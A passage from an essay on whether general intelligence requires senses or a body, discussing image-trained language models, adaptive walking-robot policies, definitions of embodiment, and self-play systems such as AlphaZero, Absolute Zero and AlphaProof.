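People can conceive of things that later turn out to be impossible. And even if Chalmers is right, he has shown only that a mind can think without senses, not that it can keep getting more intelligent. His next question is closer to the subject of the argument. He asks whether sensing *boosts* thinking, meaning whether it improves performance on tasks that have nothing essential to do with the senses.

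In *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, slides for a March 2023 debate, Chalmers (2023) recalled that before language models, most people would have expected the answer to the title's question to be yes. But when OpenAI tested GPT-4 on law exams and other standardised tests, the versions trained with and without images usually had the same or very close scores. He attributed the image-trained version's small advantages to facts that appeared in the pictures but not in the text.

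Chalmers also thinks the effect would disappear if both models received the same information. Every picture in one model's training data could be written out as text, for example as a list of colour values, and given to a text-only model. A powerful enough model could easily convert one format into the other, so he expects the two to do about equally well on text tasks. He compares this to the thought experiment about Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. If her reasoning was already perfect, seeing red for the first time when she leaves may not allow her to answer any question she couldn't answer before.

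This in effect contradicts the format claim for powerful models, but not the information claim. But it is a prediction that depends on models being good at converting between formats. Researchers can test this on models they can download and examine.

### Rectangles in code

The cleanest comparisons use what researchers call minimal pairs, in which the same language model is tested before and after training with images. Developers often make a model that accepts images by adding a vision encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into vectors, to a finished language model. They then train the combination to answer questions about pictures. This training usually changes the language model as well, so researchers can compare the two versions on questions without images.

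Linzen and two colleagues at New York University compared language models trained with and without images. They call a model weakly multimodal if it can answer questions about a picture, and strongly multimodal if learning from pictures also changes how it represents text and makes it better at problems that a person would visualise. GPT-4's exam results couldn't show strong multimodality, because law exams have little to do with shapes.

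Singh and colleagues wrote short computer programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums, and asked models to count each shape. A model received either the finished picture or the program, which lists the endpoints of every line. The lines came in random order, so the four sides of a shape could be far apart in the text. A model had to get both counts right to score a point.

One of their examples has eight lines. Four of them join up at these corners:

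(1.03, 0.00), (79.01, 1.54), (77.98, 53.53), (0.00, 51.99)

To check whether the shape is a rectangle, subtract neighbouring corners to get two adjacent sides, (77.98, 1.54) and (−1.03, 51.99). Multiplying the matching parts and adding them gives

77.98 × (−1.03) + 1.54 × 51.99 ≈ −80.32 + 80.06 = −0.26

For two sides this long, a result so close to zero means the angle is within a hundredth of a degree of 90°. Opposite sides are also equal, so this is a rectangle. The other four lines form a trapezium, with parallel sides about 79 and 50 units long and an angle of about 104° at one corner. A few lines of ordinary code could do this for any number of shapes, but a person would much rather look at the picture.

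The models did far better when they also had the picture. They came from two families, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral (whose image-trained version is called Pixtral). With only the program, the image-trained versions did no better than the originals. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning didn't help with the task either, although they made the models better at counting the total number of shapes, which a model can do by following lines until they close, without considering angles.

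Singh and colleagues also used probes to test whether the image-trained models had formed something like a picture from the text. They used one kind to read off the number of rectangles, and another to match the vectors for each program with the vectors that a purely visual network produced for the corresponding picture. Both kinds worked better than on a model with random settings, so the vectors contained some visual structure. But the models that had never learned from images contained about as much of it.

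They then trained a Qwen model to do what it hadn't learned by itself. One copy, the teacher, received the picture, while another, the student, received only the program. Training changed the student until its internal vectors resembled the teacher's. This training didn't include the counting question or any answers, but afterwards the student was substantially better at counting shapes from text, even in scenes more complicated than the ones it had trained on.

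This result is better evidence for Tintner's view than anything about light bulbs or bicycles. The program draws the picture, so the picture contains no information that isn't in the program. The student therefore gained no new facts about the test scenes. For this model, the same information was more useful as a picture than as text, as Larkin and Simon's theory of diagrams would predict. The result also counts against Chalmers's expectation that format makes no difference, although he was writing about powerful models, and these are fairly small.

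The result still doesn't establish the format claim, because the student ended up working from text and the calculation above solves the problem with arithmetic. It supports only the view that an image can make some problems easier for a particular system. It also shows that giving a system pictures may not be enough, since these models had learned from many pictures but didn't use that skill on text.

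A model that can generate images can also draw while it reasons. Singh and colleagues cite MentisOculi, a 2026 set of tests by Zeller and colleagues for models that can alternate between writing and drawing. Errors that built up from one picture to the next held these models back. Only one of the tests, a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour, can be posed without an image, and on that test the models did worse with visual material than without it. A person who sketches a sofa on a staircase can usually keep the sofa the same size from one sketch to the next. If a model can't do this, its drawings may mislead it.

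### Categories, mathematics and other text

Outside spatial problems, the effects of image training are small and inconsistent. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest gain. It compared seven language models with versions of them that developers had trained on images. Each model read a written description of a scene and answered yes-or-no questions about it. A question about a dog in the scene, for example, might call it a "canine" or an "animal". Each question came with four others that replaced that word with one from a different category, and a model scored a point only if it got all five right.

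The image-trained model did better in six of the seven pairs, even though it received no images during the test. Without the scene descriptions, most of these models did little better than guessing, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

When Qin and colleagues asked the models directly whether, say, a cat is an animal, the versions trained with and without images did about equally well in most pairs. Image training had also hardly changed how the models arranged the categories internally. Qin and colleagues conclude that it made the models better at using knowledge they already had from text. They found early signs that it helped most when members of a category look alike. Images can therefore improve reasoning about words, but in this case they seem to have added little knowledge.

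Qin and colleagues report that image training lowers models' scores on general text tests more often than it raises them. For example, Molmo, a model trained on images, scored lower than the Qwen model it was built on in MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. One reason might be that further training on images overwrites some of what a model learned from text. If so, the lower scores result from how developers add images, not from the images themselves.

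There is less evidence about mathematics. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) reports scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, before and after a new method of visual training. One model's score went from 15.33% to 14.99% and another's from 18.01% to 18.03%. Both models had already learned from images, so the comparison shows only that better visual training barely changed their arithmetic. Singh and colleagues cite another 2026 study, in which researchers gave Qwen 3 models the same mathematics problems as text, as pictures and as both. The models did best with text alone.

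A language model can benefit from training on images even when the images show only text. *See the Text* (2025) reports that a small Qwen model improved more on five ordinary text benchmarks when it was further trained on instructions supplied as pictures of text than when it was trained on the same kind of material as plain text. A picture of the word "cup" looks no more like a cup than the word itself does, so the improvement can't have come from seeing particular things. The result therefore supports neither the format claim nor the information claim.

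### Puzzles made of digits

ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a useful check on the format claim because a researcher can give a model the same puzzle as a picture or as rows of numbers. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzle files store each colour as a digit, and these digits form the rows of numbers.

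The two formats contain the same information, but they don't make it equally easy to find. Take this small grid:

0 0 3
0 3 0
3 0 0

A person sees a diagonal line in the grid, while a language model reads the grid as one long sequence, 0 0 3 0 3 0 3 0 0, in which the 3s are two places apart. If the grid were 30 squares wide, the 3s would be 29 places apart, and squares that touch vertically would be 30 apart. The sequence separates neighbouring squares, a drawback it shares with Larkin and Simon's list of facts about pulleys. But a program that knows the grid's width can still find any square's neighbours by adding or subtracting.

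If a text-only model solved these puzzles from the digits, the strong format claim would be false for them, because the model would have used spatial knowledge that it received only as symbols. The same score from a current frontier model would be weaker evidence, because developers train these models on images as well as text. A defender of the format claim could say that the model used what it learned from photographs to turn the digits into something like a picture. Singh and colleagues found no such transfer, but they tested only two families of smaller models. The result may also depend on the harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test. If the harness lets the model write and run programs, ordinary code may do the spatial processing.

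Outside researchers can't easily tell these possibilities apart, because companies reveal little about how they train their best models. They would need two versions of the same frontier model that differ only in whether they learned from images. OpenAI had something close to this with GPT-4, but compared the two versions mostly on exams written for people, where few marks depend on visualising a grid.

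## Robots that must learn their own bodies

The two-joint arm calculation worked because somebody had measured the upper arm and the forearm. On a real robot, these measurements go out of date. Gears wear, motors weaken, knees jam, and people strap parcels to the robot's back. Even two new robots of the same model differ slightly. Robots are therefore a literal test of the argument about individual bodies, because each one must control a particular body that no general description fully covers.

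Many walking robots run on a policy, a neural network that receives sensor readings and calculates where each joint should go next. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the robot can fall repeatedly without breaking anything. The simulated robot tries out movements, a formula scores the results, and the training program adjusts the network so that high-scoring movements become more likely. But the real robot and the ground it walks on never exactly match the simulation.

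### Half a second of walking

Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced a method called rapid motor adaptation in *RMA* (2021). They used the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg and has three motors in each leg.

During training, they kept changing the simulated robot and its surroundings. The load on its back varied from 0 to 6 kg, its motors from 90% to 110% of their normal strength, and the ground from very slippery to very grippy. A list *e* of 17 numbers described the current conditions: three for the load and its position, twelve for the strength of the motors, one for friction and one for the height of the ground. A small network, μ, compressed these into eight numbers, *z*. The policy, π, then calculated the next target angles for the joints, *a*, from *z*, the current sensor readings *x* and the previous targets:

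z = μ(e)

a = π(x, previous a, z)

On a real robot, nobody can supply *e*. So Kumar and colleagues trained another network, φ, to estimate *z* from the last 50 sets of readings and targets, which cover half a second:

ẑ = φ(last 50 readings and targets)

The simulator provides the correct *z*, so training can simply minimize the difference between *z* and the estimate ẑ. The estimate is possible because joints rarely move exactly as the policy commands. If a knee straightens less than usual, for example, the robot may be carrying a load.

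In simulated tests with constantly changing conditions, the robot succeeded 73.5% of the time with adaptation and 52.1% with the adaptation network switched off. A policy that received the correct values succeeded 76.2% of the time, while one that tried to estimate the 17 physical quantities themselves succeeded 56.5% of the time. Kumar and colleagues suggest that different conditions can have the same effect on the robot's movements, which makes them hard to tell apart. The policy doesn't need to distinguish them if they require the same response.

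The real A1 carried loads of up to 12 kg, as much as its own weight. With its feet wrapped in plastic, it crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. It also walked on sand and mud without failing, although it had not trained on soft ground. Tintner's example was handling mud, which is harder than walking on it, but the A1 walked on mud without a model of it or a camera.

This example supports the information claim, because general knowledge of A1s doesn't include the weight on this robot's back. It counts against the format claim, because the policy adapts using eight numbers, and training doesn't require them to mirror the parts of the robot. The numbers don't separate the body from the ground either. When the robot stepped on the oil, two of them changed and stayed different while the surface was slippery.

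The action claim is harder to judge. The robot learns about its load by moving, but the policy that was given the correct values did slightly better. Someone could weigh the parcel and type in the result, but it would be much harder to keep entering the strength of twelve motors and the slipperiness of the next patch of floor, so in practice the robot has to move to find out.

The policy also learned to walk by acting, but in a simulator. It trained for 1.2 billion steps, equivalent to about 139 days of walking at 100 steps a second, which took a desktop computer roughly a day. A robot can also walk without any practice, even in simulation. The A1's manufacturer supplies a controller that plans movements using equations for the forces on the robot. With this controller, the robot could carry more than the advertised 5 kg, but it failed on uneven foam. So acting may still be the best way to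 get a robot that walks well on difficult ground.

### One controller for many bodies

The A1 policy works for only one model of robot. Researchers have since trained policies that can each control many kinds of legged robot, so each policy also needs a way to identify the kind of body it is controlling.

One solution is to give the robot a written description of its body. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,012 computer-generated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six. They differed in size, proportions, number of knees and range of movement. The researchers trained a separate expert policy for each robot in the training set, then trained one general policy to imitate the experts. The general policy also received a description of each body, taken from a standard text file that lists a robot's parts and joints.

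After training on 817 of these bodies, the policy could make two new real robots walk, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid H1. It needed each robot's file but no further training. The H1 walked less well. The variety of bodies mattered more than the amount of data. When the researchers used only 5% of the training robots and collected more data from each, the policy soon stopped improving. In *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) trained a policy on 50 robot designs with up to 10 million variations. Their policy also worked on real robots it had not trained on.

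A text file can therefore give a policy enough information about a body to make it walk, which counts against step 3 of Tintner's argument. But the file describes the Go2 as a product, so a Go2 with a worn hip has the same file as a new one. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* that policies of this kind assume an accurate description, and that wear, loads and modifications make it inaccurate.

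Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), of the robotics company Skild AI, left out the description in *LocoFormer*. They trained a policy on about 100,000 generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The policy has to work out what body it has from what happens when it moves. It can draw on about 18 seconds of past movement, compared with half a second for the A1. Its memory also continues after a fall, so a failed attempt can help with the next one.

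They tested it in simulation on ten existing robots that it had not trained on. The score is the average distance covered towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, not a success rate.

| Policy | Average over ten robots | TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Policy with a description of the body but a short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
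| Policy trained on the robot in question | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The comparison doesn't show whether experience of a body is better than a description of it, because the policy that received a description could also look back only 64 steps, or a little over a second. Experience alone wasn't sufficient, since another policy with the same training as LocoFormer but a different type of network averaged only 0.37.

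Liu and colleagues also tested real robots. When they locked one knee of a walking Go2, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again within two or three seconds, although no robot in its training had three legs. In another test, a robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt but walked steadily on its third. When they removed the lower part of a robot's legs, it stepped on the spot for a while, then swung its thighs more widely and walked on the stumps. Liu and colleagues don't give success rates for these tests, so it is unclear how often the robots fail to recover.

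Li and colleagues used a method closer to the A1's, but their network estimates quantities that a person can read, such as the range of each joint and the weight of the trunk, from 0.4 seconds of movement. On a real Go2, it kept the robot walking with one leg locked and with a 5 kg load, almost a third of the robot's weight, while policies that didn't adapt failed. Kumar and colleagues had found that estimating physical quantities worked badly, but Li and colleagues may have had an easier problem because they varied only the joint ranges and the weight.

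Their result is an example of the information claim without the format claim. "This robot is carrying 5 kg" is an ordinary symbolic statement about an individual. The robot learned this through contact with the load, but a person with a set of scales could have written it.

A robot can also combine a description of its body with experience. In *PolyMorph*, Jeon and colleagues (2026) built a policy that receives both a file describing the robot and a running summary of its recent movements. They used it on two real four-legged robots, which walked on four, three or two legs without separate training for each arrangement.

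### What the robots knew beforehand

Each of these systems gets general knowledge from training and particular facts from the robot it controls.

| System | What training covered | What it gets from the individual robot |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | One model of robot with varied loads, motors and ground | Eight numbers estimated from 0.5 seconds of movement |
| *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws* | 817 generated bodies | Current sensor readings; the description covers only the model |
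| Liu and colleagues | About 100,000 generated bodies | Up to about 18 seconds of movement, including falls |
| Li and colleagues | One model of robot with varied joint ranges and trunk weights | Joint ranges and weight estimated from 0.4 seconds of movement |

Almost all of the learning happens before the policy controls a real robot. The robot gives it only a little information, which soon goes out of date. The estimate changes when somebody takes the parcel off the A1's back, and LocoFormer's record of a fall eventually drops out of its memory. Adapting to a particular robot is therefore not enhancement, because the lasting gain comes from earlier practice in simulation.

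This result is odd for step 4, which ties general intelligence to dealing with individual bodies, because the policies got better at that by practising on bodies that never existed.

Tintner might welcome the simulators, but they work with numbers, like the one Goertzel planned for Novamente. The robots also need them only for training. On a real robot, PolyMorph calculates each set of joint targets in about 0.37 milliseconds without simulating the movement first.

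He could also say that the general knowledge came from contact with bodies. People measured how objects fall and collide, then built those measurements into the simulator. Liu and colleagues designed the rules for generating robots by hand, following common principles of existing designs, and they acknowledge that this might be difficult for other tasks. So simulation passes on information that people gained from physical things.

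### From web pages to motor commands

A walking policy follows commands such as "forward at this speed". A robot told to put the blue cup in the sink must also recognise the cup and the sink. Many researchers use vision-language-action models for this. They start with a model that has learned from text and images on the web, then train it on recordings of robots performing tasks, often with a person operating the controls. The trained model receives a camera image and an instruction and produces motor commands. Google's RT-2, from 2023, is an early example.

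One way to do this is to turn movements into tokens. Suppose a robot's hand can move up to 10 cm left or right in one step. An engineer could number the possible movements from 0 to 200, one for each millimetre, with 100 meaning no movement. The token "137" would mean 3.7 cm to the right, and the model could predict it the way it predicts the next word. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier system by Reed and colleagues that learned by predicting the next token in data from several kinds of body.

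A robot learns different things from the two stages of training. Web pages contain many pictures of cups and sentences about washing them, which may help the robot handle a cup that was not in its recordings. Only the recordings show which motor commands make a particular arm lift a cup, but they come from far fewer bodies than a simulator can generate. According to *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, earlier datasets from real robots often covered only about ten kinds of body.

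A researcher could measure what web training contributes by training two models on the same recordings and testing both on unfamiliar objects. One would start from a web-trained model and the other from random settings. If the first did better, general knowledge would have improved a physical skill. A third model, starting from one trained only on text, would show how much of the improvement required images. A robot that benefits from photographs supports Tintner's format claim only if text could not have provided the same benefit.

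### What counts as a body

Whether robots support the argument also depends on what "body" means. In *Embodiment* (2009), Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, argues that a laptop obviously has a body because it senses the world through its keyboard and acts on it through its screen. He counts a key press as a physical interaction, just like a footstep.

Wang thinks the important difference between laptops and robots is that people make allowances for laptops. Users learn to give a program only the kinds of input it can handle, and they wait while it works. A robot on a staircase gets no such help. Instead of a body, Wang therefore requires that a system cope with uncertainty in real time and that the meaning of its symbols depend on its experience. A system can meet these requirements without being a robot, and being a robot doesn't guarantee that it will.

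Wang's example is NARS, an AI system he designed that communicates in sentences of a formal language. For NARS, the meaning of "Garfield" depends on how the system has encountered the name with other terms, such as "cat" and "lazy". In reply to Harnad's comparison with a Chinese dictionary, Wang argues that a dictionary never changes, whereas NARS gets feedback on the sentences it produces. Adding a camera would give "Garfield" more meaning, but in Wang's view NARS is already embodied without one.

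The A1 supports Wang's view that having a robot's body isn't enough. With its adaptation network switched off, the robot has the same legs and motors, but its recent experience no longer changes how it walks, and it fails more often. But Wang's definition is so broad that it hardly narrows down which experience a system needs. NARS could learn from a sentence that a robot is carrying 5 kg, but only if somebody had weighed the load. And if every program that adapts to its experience counts as embodied, the claim that an AGI needs embodiment excludes few systems.

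Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define embodiment much more narrowly, as being present in physical space. They argue that a computer program isn't embodied in this sense because it would give the same results on different hardware. They count a system as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict what will happen, understands causes and learns from experience, and they argue that a digital system could meet all four criteria.

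Motivation requires some way of ranking situations as better or worse. Ma and Narayanan think that rearranging symbols can't provide this ranking, so they require grounding in something outside the symbols. But that could be a game score or a person's approval. Understanding causes requires acting and observing the results, which a program can do with files or websites. Their own example is a language model that earns money online by selling software and data processing, while a person carries out its instructions for jobs such as identity checks.

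This is an argument for the action claim but against the need for a body. Its weakest point is the helper, who does some of what a body would do. Ma and Narayanan could answer that the system makes the decisions, and that a manager who never visits a warehouse can still run it intelligently. But that manager relies on employees to report what is on the shelves, so the information claim still applies.

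Ma and Narayanan also consider the objection that only a body can give a system physical intuition. They reply that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition, and that a system could in principle learn it from images and sound. They concede, though, that having a body "may be the only tractable way" to learn it. They may have conceded too much in the case of walking, because the policies in LocoFormer and PolyMorph learned to balance in a simulator, and by Ma and Narayanan's definition a simulated robot has no body.

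In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, a short essay for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue that an AGI does need embodiment. But their definition of embodiment includes virtual environments, so they could agree with Ma and Narayanan about what happened during a training run and still disagree about whether it involved a body.

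| | Meaning of embodiment | Laptop program that learns from conversation | Policy training in a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Behaving according to experience | Embodied | Embodied |
| Ma and Narayanan | Being present in physical space | Not embodied | Not embodied |
| Tan and Jaiswal | Sensing and acting in a physical or virtual environment, with experience like a person's | Probably not embodied | Arguably embodied |

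Tan and Jaiswal's clearest argument is that a general-purpose robot has to understand its body, though they admit this may be their least interesting argument. A child-sized robot and one the size of a truck would have to do the same job in different ways. The robot experiments support this, since a robot falls over if its policy doesn't account for a locked leg. But this shows only that physical skills require information about a body.

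They also argue that even abstract planning depends on physical limits. A system can't plan a route without knowing what the robot can fit under and which floors will hold its weight. This is a good argument for the information claim, but a written building plan can give the height of a doorway. A body becomes more useful when the plan is out of date, or when the floor is wet and nobody has reported it.

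Another of their arguments, closer to Tintner's, is that language is an interpretation of reality that leaves out most of the detail. Somebody who asks whether they can eat a banana, for example, may want to know whether it is ripe, whose it is, or whether it is made of wax. They add that explanations of ripeness ultimately rely on other people having eaten similar bananas. If so, somebody must have eaten bananas, but it doesn't follow that every system that gives advice about them must have.

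Their last argument is that, because there is no agreed test for AGI, only a robot that coped with everyday life over a long period would fully convince most careful researchers. They may be right about what would convince people, since a long trial in people's homes would test many abilities at once, and nobody could prepare the system for every situation. But a system can have an ability before anyone has convincingly demonstrated it. A test of household tasks would also fail a system that had no arms, even if it could do original mathematics.

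The robots are evidence against treating bodily skill as a measure of general intelligence. PolyMorph, which has about 330,000 adjustable numbers, can keep a robot walking on two legs, but despite its body's plentiful contact with the world, it can't answer a question or plan a meal. Tan and Jaiswal could accept this, since they think embodiment is necessary for AGI, not sufficient. To show that it is necessary for more than physical tasks, they would need a problem unrelated to movement that a system with a body can solve and a system with the same information but no body cannot.

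## Programs that improve without outside data

The walking robots got most of their skill in simulators, which engineers had built from measurements of real objects. Simulating a board game requires no measurements, because the rules define the game completely. A program given the rules of chess can work out the result of any series of moves without outside data. Games are therefore the easiest place to look for a system that becomes more capable with no new input, which is the strictest degree of isolation.

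### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a neural network with random settings, but no human games or advice.

For any position *s*, the network calculates two things:

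(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At first these are meaningless. AlphaZero then searches ahead by simulating many continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried. The search produces a second list of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it takes later moves into account. AlphaZero uses π to choose moves for both sides, and at the end the rules give the actual result, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

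l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how wrong the predicted result was. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term is smallest when p matches π, so training teaches the network to immediately prefer moves it previously needed a search to find. The third term keeps the network's settings, θ, from growing too large. After training, the next search starts from better guesses, and the cycle repeats.

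After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. In shogi it lost eight of 100 games to the champion program Elmo, and in Go it beat a version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero also discovered the 12 chess openings most popular among humans by itself.

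AlphaZero used a great deal of computation instead of outside data. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 processors to generate games, so the four hours of chess training would have taken one processor more than two years. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but they determine far more than anyone can see by reading them. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the number of possible positions as about 10⁴⁷.

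AlphaZero is a limited counterexample to the claim that nothing can improve in isolation. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so no copy learned to solve problems outside its own game. There is also a limit to how well chess can be played. Experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and a program that already played perfectly could not improve.

AlphaZero receives the board as a stack of grids that preserve the layout of the squares. A defender of the format claim could add that these grids are images. But the program calculates them from the rules and the moves so far, which requires no senses.

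### Language models that set their own exercises

Several groups have tried to repeat this success with language models. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write programming exercises and then solve them. The model proposes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to produce the output. The model then gets some of these three pieces and has to find the rest.

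Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, the input is 5 and the output is 11. Zhao and colleagues used three types of exercise:

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 5, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 11, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given a description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, write a program that also works for other pairs.

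Python checks every answer. The model also earns a reward for proposing useful exercises. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward is 1 − *s*, or zero if every attempt fails. An exercise that the model solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875.

Zhao and colleagues started with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. They then tested the trained models on coding and mathematics problems written by people. The table gives average scores before and after training, with model sizes in billions of adjustable numbers.

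| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored a combined average of 50.4, against 48.6 for the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. The improvement in mathematics is especially interesting because the exercises were all about code, whereas AlphaZero's training in chess did not improve its play at Go.

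But "zero data" refers only to the exercises. Every model in the table had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The gains also depended heavily on the starting model. The largest Qwen model gained 22.8 points in mathematics, while the Llama model gained 3.4. The exercises may have taught the models to use knowledge they already had, or the stronger models may have learned more from the exercises. The smallest Qwen model seemed to stop improving on the training exercises after about 200 steps, while the larger ones kept improving.

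Although Python is separate from the model, it gives the model no facts about the outside world. The program and its input determine the output, which a patient person could calculate by hand. A computer with no outside connections could run both the model and Python. In one sense the model acts and observes the results, as the action claim requires, but those results come entirely from calculation.

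*Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a system that writes its own training questions and answers. It uses a search engine to write them, which means it can still get new facts from documents that people wrote.

### Why the gains stop

In R-Zero, a method by Huang and colleagues, the model answers each of its own questions several times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. No program such as a Python interpreter checks the answers, so if the model makes the same mistake in five attempts out of eight, training rewards the mistake.

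In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this method for 15 rounds on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems it had not trained on was 41.58% after the second round, peaked at 42.99% after the fourth, and fell to 28.93% by the last. Its solutions also became less varied. Eight attempts at a problem produced an average of 2.6 different correct solutions at the peak, but 1.4 by the end.

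Wang and colleagues found the same rise, plateau and decline in all six self-training methods they tested, including Absolute Zero. Running code in Python can verify that an answer is right, but not that the exercise was worth doing. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that models in this kind of training tend to propose trivial programs that return their input unchanged.

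To detect the problem early, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on each round's questions and answers, then measured how well it predicted the next round's. If it predicted them as well as the old ones, the new round added little new material. In the R-Zero run, this happened one round before accuracy peaked. Stopping when this happened raised the average final accuracy across the six methods from 39.01% to 46.32%.

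Stopping prevents the decline but produces no further progress. Wang and colleagues trained the model from their own improved method on outside problems after the stopping point, and its average mathematics score rose by another 2.12 points. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) also recommends mixing in a limited number of human examples, because a model that learns only from itself tends to reinforce its own biases.

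A model can reach this plateau even when it has all the facts it needs. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The text of each puzzle determines who is who. Self-training improved the models, but they usually still did worse than models trained with the correct answers. One model, Gemma 12B, nearly caught up when it criticised and revised its own answers over several turns. Since the puzzles contained all the facts needed to solve them, the difference must have come from how the models learned.

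### Proof checkers

*SPELL* (2025) points out that training that relies on running code works only where a program can check the answer. Mathematicians can check much more with Lean, a computer language for writing proofs. A program verifies every step of a Lean proof, so a persuasive but invalid argument fails.

AlphaProof uses Lean in a training loop like AlphaZero's. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it combines AlphaZero's algorithm with a language model that had already learned from existing data. Few people had written proofs in Lean, so DeepMind trained another model to translate about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each problem and trained on every proof that Lean verified.

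At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, but neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point below a gold medal. The systems had some advantages over the students. People translated the problems into Lean, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

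AlphaProof also continued to train during the competition. It generated variations of a contest problem and learned from the ones it could prove until it found a full solution. It therefore solved a harder problem by working on easier ones it had made up. It is unclear from this result how much of AlphaProof's ability came from the loop and how much from earlier training.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tried to keep such a loop going for longer. One copy of a model tries to prove theorems in Lean, while a second invents easier problems related to those the first has not yet proved. If the second copy earns rewards only for difficulty, it learns to produce needlessly complicated statements. In one test, more than 80% of its problems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B". Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third copy, which scores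 each problem for relevance and clarity.

After 200 rounds, the model, which has 7 billion adjustable numbers, had proved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a related model with 671 billion. But the larger model made only four attempts at each theorem, while the smaller one made eight per round, or 1,600 in all, and trained on its successes. The count also includes the theorems the smaller model practised on, so it doesn't show that this model became better than the larger one at unfamiliar mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison, and fitted curves suggest that the new method would eventually prove about 7% more of the targets than it would.

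In theory, such a loop could continue for a long time. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe theorems as points in a network, where related theorems are neighbours. They show that if the network is well connected and the prover can reliably learn from nearby theorems, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially. But a system could keep proving trivial theorems forever, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and then 2 + 1 = 3, without learning anything useful. Chen and Li therefore also propose a way to make the invented theorems more varied.

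These systems differ in how much they received from people before the loop began.

| System | Human material at the start | Source of problems | Check on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules of the game | Its own games | Rules of the game |
| Absolute Zero | A model trained on human text | The model, after one example | Python |
| R-Zero | A model trained on human text | The model | The model's most common answer |
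| AlphaProof | A trained language model and about a million problems | People, plus its own variations | Lean |
| Bailey and colleagues' system | A trained Lean prover and 3,323 problems | People, plus its own easier problems | Lean |

Only AlphaZero started without human examples, and it is also the narrowest system. The language models improved more broadly, but some of that breadth probably came from the text they had already learned from.

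### Model collapse

The decline in Wang and colleagues' experiment resembles model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety. Researchers often discuss model collapse in connection with the internet, since new models may train on pages that older models generated.

A simple calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose a collection contains 100 different sentences, one of which is about quaggas, an extinct relative of the zebra. A very crude "model" produces a new collection by picking a sentence at random 100 times, with repeats allowed. The chance that it never picks the quagga sentence is

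0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

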